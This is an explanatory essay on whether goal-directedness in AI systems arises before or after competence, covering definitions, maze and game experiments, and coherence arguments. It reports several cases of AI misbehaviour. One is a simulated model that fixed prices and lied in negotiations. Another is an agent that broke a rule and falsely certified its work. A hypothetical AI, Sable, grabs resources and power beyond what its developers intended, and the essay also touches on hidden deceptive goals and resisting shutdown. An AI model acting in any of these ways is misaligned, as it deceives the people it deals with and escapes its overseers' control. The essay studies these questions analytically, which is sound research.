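# Does goal-directedness in AI systems emerge before or after competence at pursuing goals?

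## What does it mean to ask which comes first?

An AI system can fail at a task because it is not aiming at the goal, or because it is aiming at it without the skill to reach it. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised towards some outcome. Competence, or capability, is the ability to bring about an outcome when aiming at it. An untrained system has neither and a trained one may have a good deal of both, so it makes sense to ask which came first. People who work on AI safety give conflicting answers, partly because they disagree about what a goal is and partly because they mean different things by "first".

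### The systems and the tools

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, programs made of layers of connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers train a network on examples or let it practise, and that an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, when the network makes mistakes. Developers do not write the network's behaviour or goals by hand, so researchers have to find out after training what it aims at, if anything.

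In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward, based on the results. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to what it does. A policy for a maze might take in a picture of the maze and output a move up, down, left or right.

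A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a common training method, in which a long stage of prediction, known as pretraining, is followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that come from human judgements. Such a model becomes a language model agent when it is given tools and allowed to act over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples of agents' actions.

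A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, which lets researchers later test the model as it was at that point. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its units while it runs. Researchers use probes because nobody can make sense of billions of weights by looking at them, as Rajcic and Søgaard note in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

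### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A test score is only indirect evidence of competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A system can have a skill and not use it, often because of a propensity, meaning what the system tends to do rather than what it can do.

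*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. The red pot holds $100, the blue pot holds $101, and the system slightly prefers red. It takes the red pot and fails, even if it can tell which number is larger. If the blue pot held $200, the system would choose correctly despite the same preference. The paper bases a formal distinction on cases like this one, between capabilities, where having more never hurts, and propensities such as caution about risk, where too much or too little can do damage.

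Research on AI systems that might escape human control makes the same distinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes capabilities as what could allow a system to become uncontrollable, and propensities as what indicate whether it would use those capabilities that way.

Goal-directedness is a propensity rather than a capability, at least on one of several rival definitions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the propensity to use one's capabilities and resources for a given goal. An agent that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest possible tower, but on this definition it can still be fully goal-directed if it does the best its measuring allows. The forum writer adamShimi made a similar point about the board game Go in *Focus* (2020).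 AlphaGo would lose consistently to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo was no longer directed at winning.

### Goals a system is given and goals of its own

An assigned goal comes from the prompt or task description, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. A system's own goal is an outcome it tends to pursue across situations without being told to. The two are easy to confuse because a language model agent that works hard at whatever it is assigned looks purposeful, even though it may have no goal of its own. For example, an agent told to argue for a new road one day and against the same road the next may do both with equal diligence.

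Everitt and colleagues say they tested only goals written in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, which could conflict with a prompted goal such as stacking blocks with great precision. Pretraining complicates matters further. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate, but a model can represent someone's goal without sharing it, as a novelist can with a villain's.

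Simple agents that take no prompt give clearer examples of AI systems with goals of their own. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as capably as before. Reaching the end was a proxy goal, meaning one that matched the intended goal of getting the coin during training but differed from it elsewhere. It was also a misaligned goal, meaning a goal of the agent's own that differs from what the developers intended. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

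An agent's own goal can be a set of preferences over several targets. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) took agents trained only in mazes with one object and put them in mazes with two. The agents chose consistently enough for Brown and Young to rank the objects by preference, although their reward had never depended on such a choice.

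### Two agents with the same score

Suppose developers train two agents to find cheese in mazes. Each maze also holds a ball, which carries no reward. Each agent reaches the cheese in 50 of 100 runs.

Two agents can each reach the cheese in half of their runs through a maze, but for different reasons. The poor navigator always heads for the cheese but gets lost half the time. The coin-flipper never takes a wrong turn, but it picks the cheese or a ball at random and goes straight there. Two small changes to the test would tell them apart. Removing the ball would let the coin-flipper reach the cheese every time, and removing the walls would do the same for the poor navigator.

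| Times the agent reaches the cheese in 100 runs | Poor navigator | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese and ball | 50 | 50 |
| Same maze, no ball | 50 | 100 |
| Open room with cheese and ball | 100 | 50 |

The two problems also need different fixes. Practice at finding routes would help the poor navigator but not the coin-flipper. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with a good map of its surroundings but a mistaken estimate of what is worth reaching. As its map improves, the agent will get to the wrong place more reliably.

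Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment close to this imaginary one. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, varying only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and its practice mazes. Then they tested every agent on 1,000 new mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem instead. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. Trained agents averaged 4, while an agent moving at random averaged 96. They measured preference by which object the agent picked up first. Most agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem. Several kept their skill but preferred neither object.

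The match is imperfect because neither test object was the one these agents had practised on, so an indifferent agent had not failed at anything it had learned. It could also be described as perfectly directed at the goal "reach any object", though whether that description is fair depends on what counts as a goal. Real agents can be messier still. The network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) goes to the cheese in some mazes and, in others, to the top-right corner, where the cheese always lay during training. An agent with two goals, each of which prevails in certain mazes, could have the same success rate as an agent that chooses at random.

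### Three time axes

"First" can refer to training time. Suppose a maze agent is tested halfway through training. If it heads for the goal but often gets lost, the aim came first. If it navigates well but chooses its destination at random, the skill came first. An ordinary learning curve can't distinguish these cases. For example, *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained with its method on one large maze entered the goal region in 18.4% of episodes at 10 million steps, 23.8% at 25 million and 29.9% at 50 million. These figures fit either order because they don't show where the agents were heading in the other episodes.

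"First" can also refer to scale. The comparison is then between finished models, from weaker to stronger, and the question is whether the weak ones resemble the poor navigator or the coin-flipper. This cannot replace a comparison of checkpoints, because a small model at the end of its training is not the same as a large model in the middle of its own. Scale has also become a looser notion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Two models that differ in scale will often differ in how they were trained too.

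Finally, "first" can refer to the steps of a single task. The weights normally stay fixed during the task and the prompt states the goal from the first step, so the question is whether the agent keeps pursuing it. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a model that had to put together a course schedule. It recognised that only courses at one level were allowed, broke that rule while fixing a problem with the credit limit, and then wrongly certified its own work. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) treats forming the right goal and keeping it stable as separate abilities, either of which can fail without the other. An agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal is called goal drift.

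The order need not be the same on all three axes. A maze agent typically starts training from random weights, with neither a goal nor skill. A language model starts reinforcement learning with skills from pretraining, so it has some competence before the later training instils any goal of its own. When the same model is given a task, the order may look reversed, because the goal is present from the first step and the model still has to work out how to reach it. Across scale, stronger models could be better at both aiming and executing, and either ability could be ahead of the other.

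### Four possible answers

- Goals first. The system aims at an outcome before it is any good at reaching it, like a beginner at Go. The measure that adamShimi proposes builds in something like this answer: it treats nearly every policy that reinforcement learning produces on the way to a goal, half-trained ones included, as fully aimed at that goal. But adamShimi grants that some minimum of competence may be necessary, since very bad play makes it debatable whether the player is trying to win at all.

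- Competence first. The system becomes skilled at pursuing whatever it is handed and only later settles into goals of its own. The essay *Early stage goal-directednesss* works through a thought experiment about an AI called Sable. Sable starts with a jumble of trained habits, such as obeying instructions and trying a new strategy when the old one fails. It sorts out the conflicts between them only after it has gained the resources to examine its own aims.

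- Both together. Soares (2023), in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, finds it odd even to treat the two as distinct properties. A system that carries out long plans and finds a way round each new obstacle is, on this view, already steering the world towards some particular state. Neither property could then run far ahead of the other, at least on long tasks.

- No fact of the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so its behaviour cannot reveal whether it is looking for some. A goal-directedness score, they conclude, only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. If they are right, two researchers with different models could find opposite orders in the same system and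 neither would have made a mistake.

An answer also needs to specify the timescale and the kind of goal. For example, a system could become competent during training before it develops goals of its own, yet within a task be assigned a goal before it becomes competent at pursuing it.

If goals come first, testers have a chance to spot a misaligned goal while the system is still bad at pursuing it. If competence comes first, a capable system could pass every early test because it has no misaligned goal yet, then acquire one later, when it already has the skills to pursue it.

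## What counts as pursuing a goal?

Whether a half-trained system already has a goal depends on what counts as having one. Some researchers define goals by what a system does, and others by how it works inside, how it reacts when an outcome stops being worth having, or where the goal came from. Some systems have goals under one definition but not another. Some of these definitions also settle in advance whether goals or competence appear earlier in training.

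Four cases help to tell the accounts apart:

- A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off when it is warm enough.
- A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow and comes back out for the cricket. In a story that philosophers often retell, an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the check. The wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and it does this every time the cricket moves.
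- A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and chooses the move that leads to the best-scoring positions.
- A language model plays a pirate hunting for treasure because a user asked it to.

### Predicting what a system will do

The best-known behavioural account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system treats it as having beliefs and desires, and expects it to act rationally on them. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from its physics or its design. On this account, a system has a goal if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour more accurately than the alternatives do, or with much less work.

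The chess program fits easily. Few people could work out its next move from its code, but anyone who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it won't give its queen away for nothing. Dennett counts thermostats too, although someone who knows the wiring gains little by assuming that a thermostat wants warmth. The wasp seems to be trying to stock its nest until the experimenter moves the cricket. After that, a description of its routine predicts its behavior better than the goal does. Assuming that the pirate wants treasure helps predict its behavior during the role-play, but the user can end the role-play with one sentence.

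The comparison with other explanations is essential because any behaviour fits some goal. A rock lying in a field, for example, behaves as if it wanted to stay there. But Dennett doesn't specify how much better the intentional explanation has to be, and people adopt it very readily. Users grew attached to the early chatbot ELIZA, which did little more than spot keywords and rephrase what people typed as questions.

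An older behavioural account grew out of work in the 1940s on self-regulating machines, such as heat-seeking missiles. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out its two conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise stop it. The thermostat meets both conditions, since it can warm a cold room or a cool one and it compensates for an open window. The wasp is persistent about getting the cricket to the entrance, but apparently not about getting it into the nest.

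This account has difficulty explaining failure. It is hard to say how a machine that overshoots its target every time differs from one that has no target. Half-trained agents raise the same difficulty because they fail so often. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also that of catching a bird.

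An obvious repair is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Tugby shows that simple versions of this repair go wrong:

- The cat's owner might offer it salmon just as the mouse appears. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one.
- The cat would also go after a bowl of cream, although it had not been waiting for cream.
- A bird of prey that always misses slightly, and so wounds its prey without killing it, would look as if wounding were its goal.

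Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help much, because nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just whatever prevents the outcome, the condition is trivially true. Tugby does not rule out that this condition could be fixed, but suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains what a system would do in other circumstances.

The salmon and the cream are minor problems for people who test AI systems, because testers can run many variations and don't need a definition that covers every conceivable one. The bird is a more serious problem because a poor hunter with one goal can behave just like a good hunter with another, so testers could confuse goals with skill, the mistake they most need to avoid.

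### Looking inside

On structural accounts, a system has a goal if it contains a representation of an outcome and that representation guides its actions. An influential version, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser produced by a training process. Training is also a search, for weights that earn a high reward, and its objective may differ from the mesa-optimiser's.

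A conventional chess program is an optimiser but not a mesa-optimiser, because programmers wrote its search by hand. The thermostat has a target but doesn't search for ways to reach it, and the wasp's loop suggests a fixed routine. The pirate's dialogue doesn't show whether the language model is planning a treasure hunt or only predicting what a pirate in a story would say next.

Richard Ngo, who worked on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, doubts that "explicit representation" is a clear enough idea, since it is hard to say what a human brain represents explicitly, if anything. Some evidence from animals also suggests that a goal need not be represented at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite an experiment in which the brains of mice encoded progress at each step of a task. A mouse could apparently reach its goal by tracking how far along it was.

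Ngo and adamShimi argued about whether behaviour or structure should define goal-directedness. adamShimi reasoned that because safety depends only on what a system does, two systems with the same behaviour must be equally goal-directed. Ngo replied that nobody will ever meet two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but think differently, unless one is an infinite lookup table, so such cases shouldn't shape the concept. In practice, people observe only part of a system's behaviour, and knowing how it works helps them predict the rest. For example, the full AlphaGo system searches through many possible games, but one of its networks plays Go very well without that search. Their moves would be hard to tell apart, but the difference matters for predicting what each will do on an unfamiliar board. Another commenter objected to adamShimi's inference, arguing that if goals cause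 behaviour, there is no reason to define them by their effects.

adamShimi gave some ground in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. The post still treats behaviour as what people ultimately care about, but it accepts that examining a system's structure is probably the only practical way to check for goal-directedness. One reader asked about deception, since a system with a hidden goal could behave in almost any way for a time. adamShimi answered that it would have to start pursuing the goal eventually. That seems right, but it is little help to someone who has to test the system beforehand.

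A structural account is easiest to apply when a system divides neatly into parts. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes a clean system as one with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in it. If training changes the goal, the same engine pursues the new one. In a messy system, goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and local desires, with no sharp line between the system's goals and its capabilities. Carlsmith links messiness to being "sphex-ish", or rigid like the Sphex wasp, and treats both as matters of degree. Humans are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task on request, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar.

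Carlsmith gives the example of two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will hesitate and feel disgust however hard he tries. Bob's values therefore affect his competence. If AI systems are like Bob, their goals and their competence don't develop separately, and the question of which came first may have only a rough answer.

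How messy a system is may depend on its training. Carlsmith suggests that pressure to cope with many environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favours rules of thumb. For example, a bond trader's instincts can work better than careful reasoning in the bond market but lead to bad trades in cryptocurrency.

An internal target also doesn't guarantee that a system will act consistently. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea uses "coherence" loosely to mean that an agent does not keep undermining its own aims. A dinner guest who holds back at the buffet to impress friends, then gorges a minute later, lacks coherence. Behavioural accounts already require some coherence, because no goal would predict the behaviour of a system that constantly undid its own work. Structural accounts do not, so Shea argues that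 they should require it separately. Shea also thinks coherence becomes more important as systems get better at choosing and controlling their behaviour, because they have more ways to work against themselves.

### Taking away the value

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) defines a goal-directed action as one that an agent chooses for the outcome it expects. A habit is a response to a cue that was present when the action earned a reward, regardless of what the outcome is worth now. Psychologists tell the two apart with a test called outcome devaluation, which AI researchers can also use. The experimenter trains an action, makes its outcome worthless and sees whether the action stops.

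*Investigating habits* describes an early version by the psychologist Adams. Animals learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which made the animals feel sick, and returned them to the task without food. If the lever had still delivered food, an animal could have pressed it, tasted the food it now disliked and learned from that to stop. An animal that presses less without tasting the food again must know what the lever used to bring and be using what it has learned about the food.

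A gentler method is to let the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever to earn food of one flavour. They then had 45 minutes to eat that flavour or, on a different test day, another one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

Longer training can change the result. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the classic finding that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. Simulations have reproduced it. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, agents trained for 40,000 to 320,000 steps before the researchers devalued their outcome, and those with less training changed their behavior faster. By this measure, goal-directedness comes early and fades as practice makes the action automatic,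 although the agent can still perform it.

The classic finding that long training turns goal-directed actions into habits is less secure than its status suggests. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that actions remained goal-directed in many studies even after extensive training. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce habits in people in five experiments and failed each time. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, also warn that if the procedure doesn't devalue the outcome properly, a goal-directed action will look like a habit, because a rat that still likes the food has a reason to keep pressing for it.

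The test is hard to apply to a thermostat, because the only way to make 20 degrees worthless to it is to turn the dial, which gives it a new target. A wasp would fail the test if it sealed its burrow after someone had emptied it. If programmers reversed the scores in the chess program, so that losing counted as winning, it would start searching for ways to lose. A network that had learned to choose good moves without search would keep playing to win until someone retrained it.

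*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* suggests two ways to devalue an outcome for an AI agent. Researchers can set its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or they can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The second is easy to try on the pirate. If he were told that the chest is full of sand, he would presumably stop digging. But the language model would write that because it is what a pirate would do, so the test could show that the character has a goal without showing whether the model has one.

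### Where the goal came from

One can accept that AI systems have goals but deny that the goals are really theirs. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that these are externally imposed, whereas living things have purposes of their own. Shea holds that the purposes are externally imposed even when AI systems pursue goals their developers did not want. The difference does not depend on being made of living matter. Shea thinks AI systems could move towards having their own purposes, and sees tiny hints of this already.

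By this standard, the wasp has a purpose of its own despite its rigid routine, while the thermostat, the language model and even the flexible chess program lack one. Shea's phrase also means something different from "own goal" as defined earlier, since the video-game agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had its own goal but not a purpose of its own in Shea's sense.

Other philosophers trace goals to different origins. A common view in biology is that hearts have the goal of beating because natural selection favoured hearts that beat. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead ground goals in the way autonomous systems maintain themselves. Tugby explains that the cybernetic tradition rejected origins as a criterion because a system that came about by accident could still be goal-directed, and a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill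 innocent people against its designer's intentions. Origins may well matter for the moral status of AI systems, but people at risk from a system mainly need to know what goal it is pursuing.

### Are goals objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that none of this can make goal-directedness an objective property. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Researchers can look for a goal either in a system's behaviour or in its internal states.
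2. Any behavioural measure relies on a formal model of the agent, its options and its possible goals, and the score depends on the choice of model.
3. Behaviour cannot single out one goal from more specific or less specific versions of it.
4. Internal states cannot single it out either, because different systems can realise the same goal in different ways, and because a goal can depend partly on things outside the system.
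5. So a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and does not reveal an underlying property of the system.

In support of the second premise, they imagine a mouse in a maze with a black hole where the cheese should be. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it walks, so even random behaviour is optimal. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole as a goal depends on the model's definition of having an effect on the outcome. They also imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling each animal's guesses about the other soon requires too much computation.

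These cases don't fully establish Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion. They themselves regard the single-mouse puzzles as technical problems that researchers could fix, perhaps by estimating an agent's capabilities first, as Everitt and colleagues do. The difficulty of modelling two mice shows that goals can be hard to measure, but the goals could still exist.

The third premise is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. But many of these possibilities would lead to different behaviour, so an experimenter can tell them apart by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand. Ramanauskas and Şimşek separated colour from shape in the same way, by giving their agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Such tests will never eliminate every alternative, but they only need to eliminate the ones that would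 change behaviour in situations people care about.

For the fourth premise, Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They take this to show that the mouse's goal is not entirely inside the mouse. A safety researcher would more likely say that yellowness is a proxy goal, and would test this by offering the mouse something yellow that isn't cheese, such as a lemon.

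Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into two classes and never acted in an environment. Rajcic and Søgaard also probed raw weights, whereas researchers usually probe activations. They concede that the type of probe may explain the result, though they suspect a deeper reason.

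Other researchers are more hopeful about finding goals inside a system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one.

Even the conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because other people can check how well a particular model predicts a particular system. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using goal-directedness measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions plainly.

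### Definitions that settle the order

If goal-directedness means acting near-optimally for some outcome, a system must already be competent to count as goal-directed. An agent that aims for the cheese in a maze but keeps getting lost would not qualify, and no experiment could find goal-directedness emerging before competence. If goal-directedness instead means having an internal target, an agent can have that target long before it is good at reaching it.

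| Meaning of goal-directedness | Can it come before competence? | Can competence come before it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting near-optimally for an outcome | No | Yes |
| Making the best use of whatever skill one has | Yes | Yes |
| Being easiest to predict as a goal-seeker | Yes, given some minimal skill | Yes |
| Having an internal target that guides search | Yes, given some ability to search | Yes |
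| Changing course when the outcome loses its value | Yes, once the agent knows what its action brings | Yes |
| Having purposes of one's own, in Shea's sense | Yes, as in a newborn animal | Yes, as in current AI systems |

In 2021, adamShimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman separated two kinds of competence: how far a system can get towards its goal, and how efficiently it moves towards it. They found that on behavioural accounts, a system needs only a minimal ability to get towards its goal, but counts as more goal-directed the more efficiently it does so. Structural accounts don't require even that minimal ability, because a system's internal goal may not show in its behaviour. So on a behavioural measure, an agent that learns to take shorter routes may appear to become more goal-directed even if its aim has not changed. The definition could therefore partly explain a graph in which goal-directedness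 and skill rise together.

Ngo's own account lists six ingredients of goal-directedness, among them planning, flexibility and an understanding that one is part of the world. Ngo expects that systems will need to develop these abilities in training. A system that scored highly on all six would already be competent at many things, so on this account too, full goal-directedness could hardly come before every kind of competence.

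Halfway through training, a maze agent might take 40 steps to reach cheese 10 steps away. A researcher who requires near-optimal routes would conclude that the agent is not yet goal-directed. Another researcher studying the same checkpoint might find that the network already represents the cheese's position, and that altering this representation sends the agent somewhere else. That researcher would conclude that the goal came before the skill.

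## What reasons are there to expect one order or the other?

People who share a definition of goal-directedness can still expect different orders, because they disagree about where an AI system's goals would come from. Some think difficult tasks require goals. Others expect a system to work out its goals once it is capable enough to examine itself, or to absorb them from the people whose writing it learned to imitate. Most of these arguments concern training time or scale.

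### Steering past obstacles

Soares's argument in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* starts from two observations about the AI systems of 2023. They were bad at long tasks such as large, novel engineering projects, and they did not seem to want much. Soares regards these as nearly the same fact. "Wanting" here refers only to behaviour. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The reasoning is roughly this:

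1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system that wandered off towards a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish such a task.
3. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks keeps steering back towards some target.
4. To keep steering towards a target despite obstacles is to want it, in the behavioural sense.
5. So systems that are good at long tasks want things, and become more wanting as they become more able.

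If this is right, wanting and competence at long tasks should rise together, both during training and across scale. Soares admits that the link seems almost tautological, and the fourth step of the argument is a definition. The argument doesn't cover short tasks. A system could be very good at five-minute jobs, which seldom go wrong in unexpected ways, without much wanting.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that more powerful systems would probably want more, but thought Soares overstated the connection. One of Soares's examples of a long task was writing a series of books with lots of foreshadowing. Christiano pointed out that an author can decide what will happen, note it down, and drop hints while writing, and none of these steps takes much persistence. A defender of Soares could answer that this works only when little goes wrong. If an engineering team's only supplier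 goes bankrupt, a written plan is no help unless somebody notices the problem and finds another way to reach the same goal. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where unexpected problems are common.

Soares also claims, with less support, that the target need not be what developers trained for or what users asked for. Natural selection favored human ancestors who left more descendants, but those ancestors wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. Pursuing those things led people to have children until they invented birth control.

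This claim needs a premise that the first argument does not supply. An agent that persistently pursues whatever goal its prompt names would fit all five steps without having any goal of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, ran a business with instructions to maximise profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This behaviour looks like wanting in Soares's sense, and it did harm, but it is no evidence that the model would seek profit without being told to.

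Developers may not need to build systems with long-term goals of their own. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that they should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that the most important motives for this are about actions rather than outcomes. An accountant who won't forge an invoice, whatever the payoff, has such a motive. But Carlsmith concedes that a system with even some long-term goals might look for the nearest strategy that these motives don't rule out. An agent that is very good at getting around obstacles could also come to treat its own rules as obstacles.

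### Skill first, then a settled aim

*Early stage goal-directednesss* describes how a system could get from assigned goals to its own. Its thought experiment uses Sable, an AI from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable works on mathematical problems that its developers have set. On a hard enough problem, its trained tendency to obey conflicts with its trained tendency to keep trying new strategies.

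1. A capable system that is stuck on an assigned problem will notice that more resources would help.
2. If training has not made it perfectly obedient, it will sometimes try to get more than its developers meant to give it.
3. With more resources, it has more freedom to examine its own tendencies.
4. Conflicts among those tendencies cost it something, so it will resolve them.
5. So it ends up with unified goals of its own, some time after it became capable.

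Sable can take the first two steps without any grand ambition, because extra computing power is useful for the mathematics. Later, it is like a person who wants ice cream, a slimmer figure, respect and fun, and who has to reconcile these wants somehow, in a way no one could have predicted from the list. The order isn't strict. According to the essay, Sable would most likely seek power and work out its goals in parallel, because power is useful for almost any goal. The second stage might follow quickly, or happen gradually if a company keeps training the system while people use it.

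One commenter asked why the system's goals should become stranger as it reflects. The commenter argued that when simple rules of thumb fail, it is sensible to fall back on more reliable ones, and that training would favour this response whether it consisted of imitating people, grading each step of the work or grading the result. The author answered that hard problems force a system to search more widely for solutions. The commenter replied that this explains why its methods would be surprising, but not why its goals would be. Both accepted that people can make informed guesses about which goals would emerge, though the author still expects them to be weird.

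This dispute is about which goals the system would settle on and doesn't affect the order. If the commenter is right, Sable still becomes capable first and settles its aims later, but those aims are closer to what its developers wanted. The order depends more on the fourth premise, that conflicting tendencies put a system at a disadvantage. The essay's reason is that Sable would otherwise be "dutch-booking itself", a reference to an older argument.

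### The price of inconsistency

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. A trader can swap the agent's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. The agent then has an apple again and is three cents poorer.

An agent that maximises expected utility is safe from this. It gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by how likely the outcomes are, and chooses the option with the highest total. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing in 2023, reconstructs the usual argument in *There are no coherence theorems*:

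1. Theorems show that an agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act like expected utility maximisers.

People usually go on to infer that such systems will look goal-directed, gather resources and resist being shut down. If that were right, systems would develop consistent goals as they were scaled up, whatever their developers intended.

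Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this last inference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the objection to two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates it with a creature that only twitches on the ground. If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else, the creature maximises it perfectly, although it isn't trying to bring anything about. The same difficulty arises with the rock that behaves as if it wanted to stay in its field.

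One reply to the objection is to restrict what the agent can care about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assumes that every action has one certain result and that only the state at some final time has value, so the agent can't value twitching for its own sake. If an agent ends up in the red room when it could have reached the blue one, and on another occasion does the reverse, no ranking that puts one room above the other fits its choices. Another reply is that developers train AI systems to achieve results, so a system that goes round in circles gets a low reward. Both replies assume that the agent cares about outcomes. That may well be true, but if so, it is because of how people build AI systems and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

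Grace defends a more modest claim, that an agent which already cares a little about outcomes has a reason to reconcile its conflicting urges, and that this creates some pressure towards stronger goal-directedness. Grace is unsure how strong the pressure is, or whether it exists at all for systems with no goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". Shah thought this version made sense, but maintained that no theorem shows that an intelligent agent must have even weak goals. On this view, the pressure towards consistency could organise an agent's goals as it becomes more capable, but the goals would first have to come from something else.

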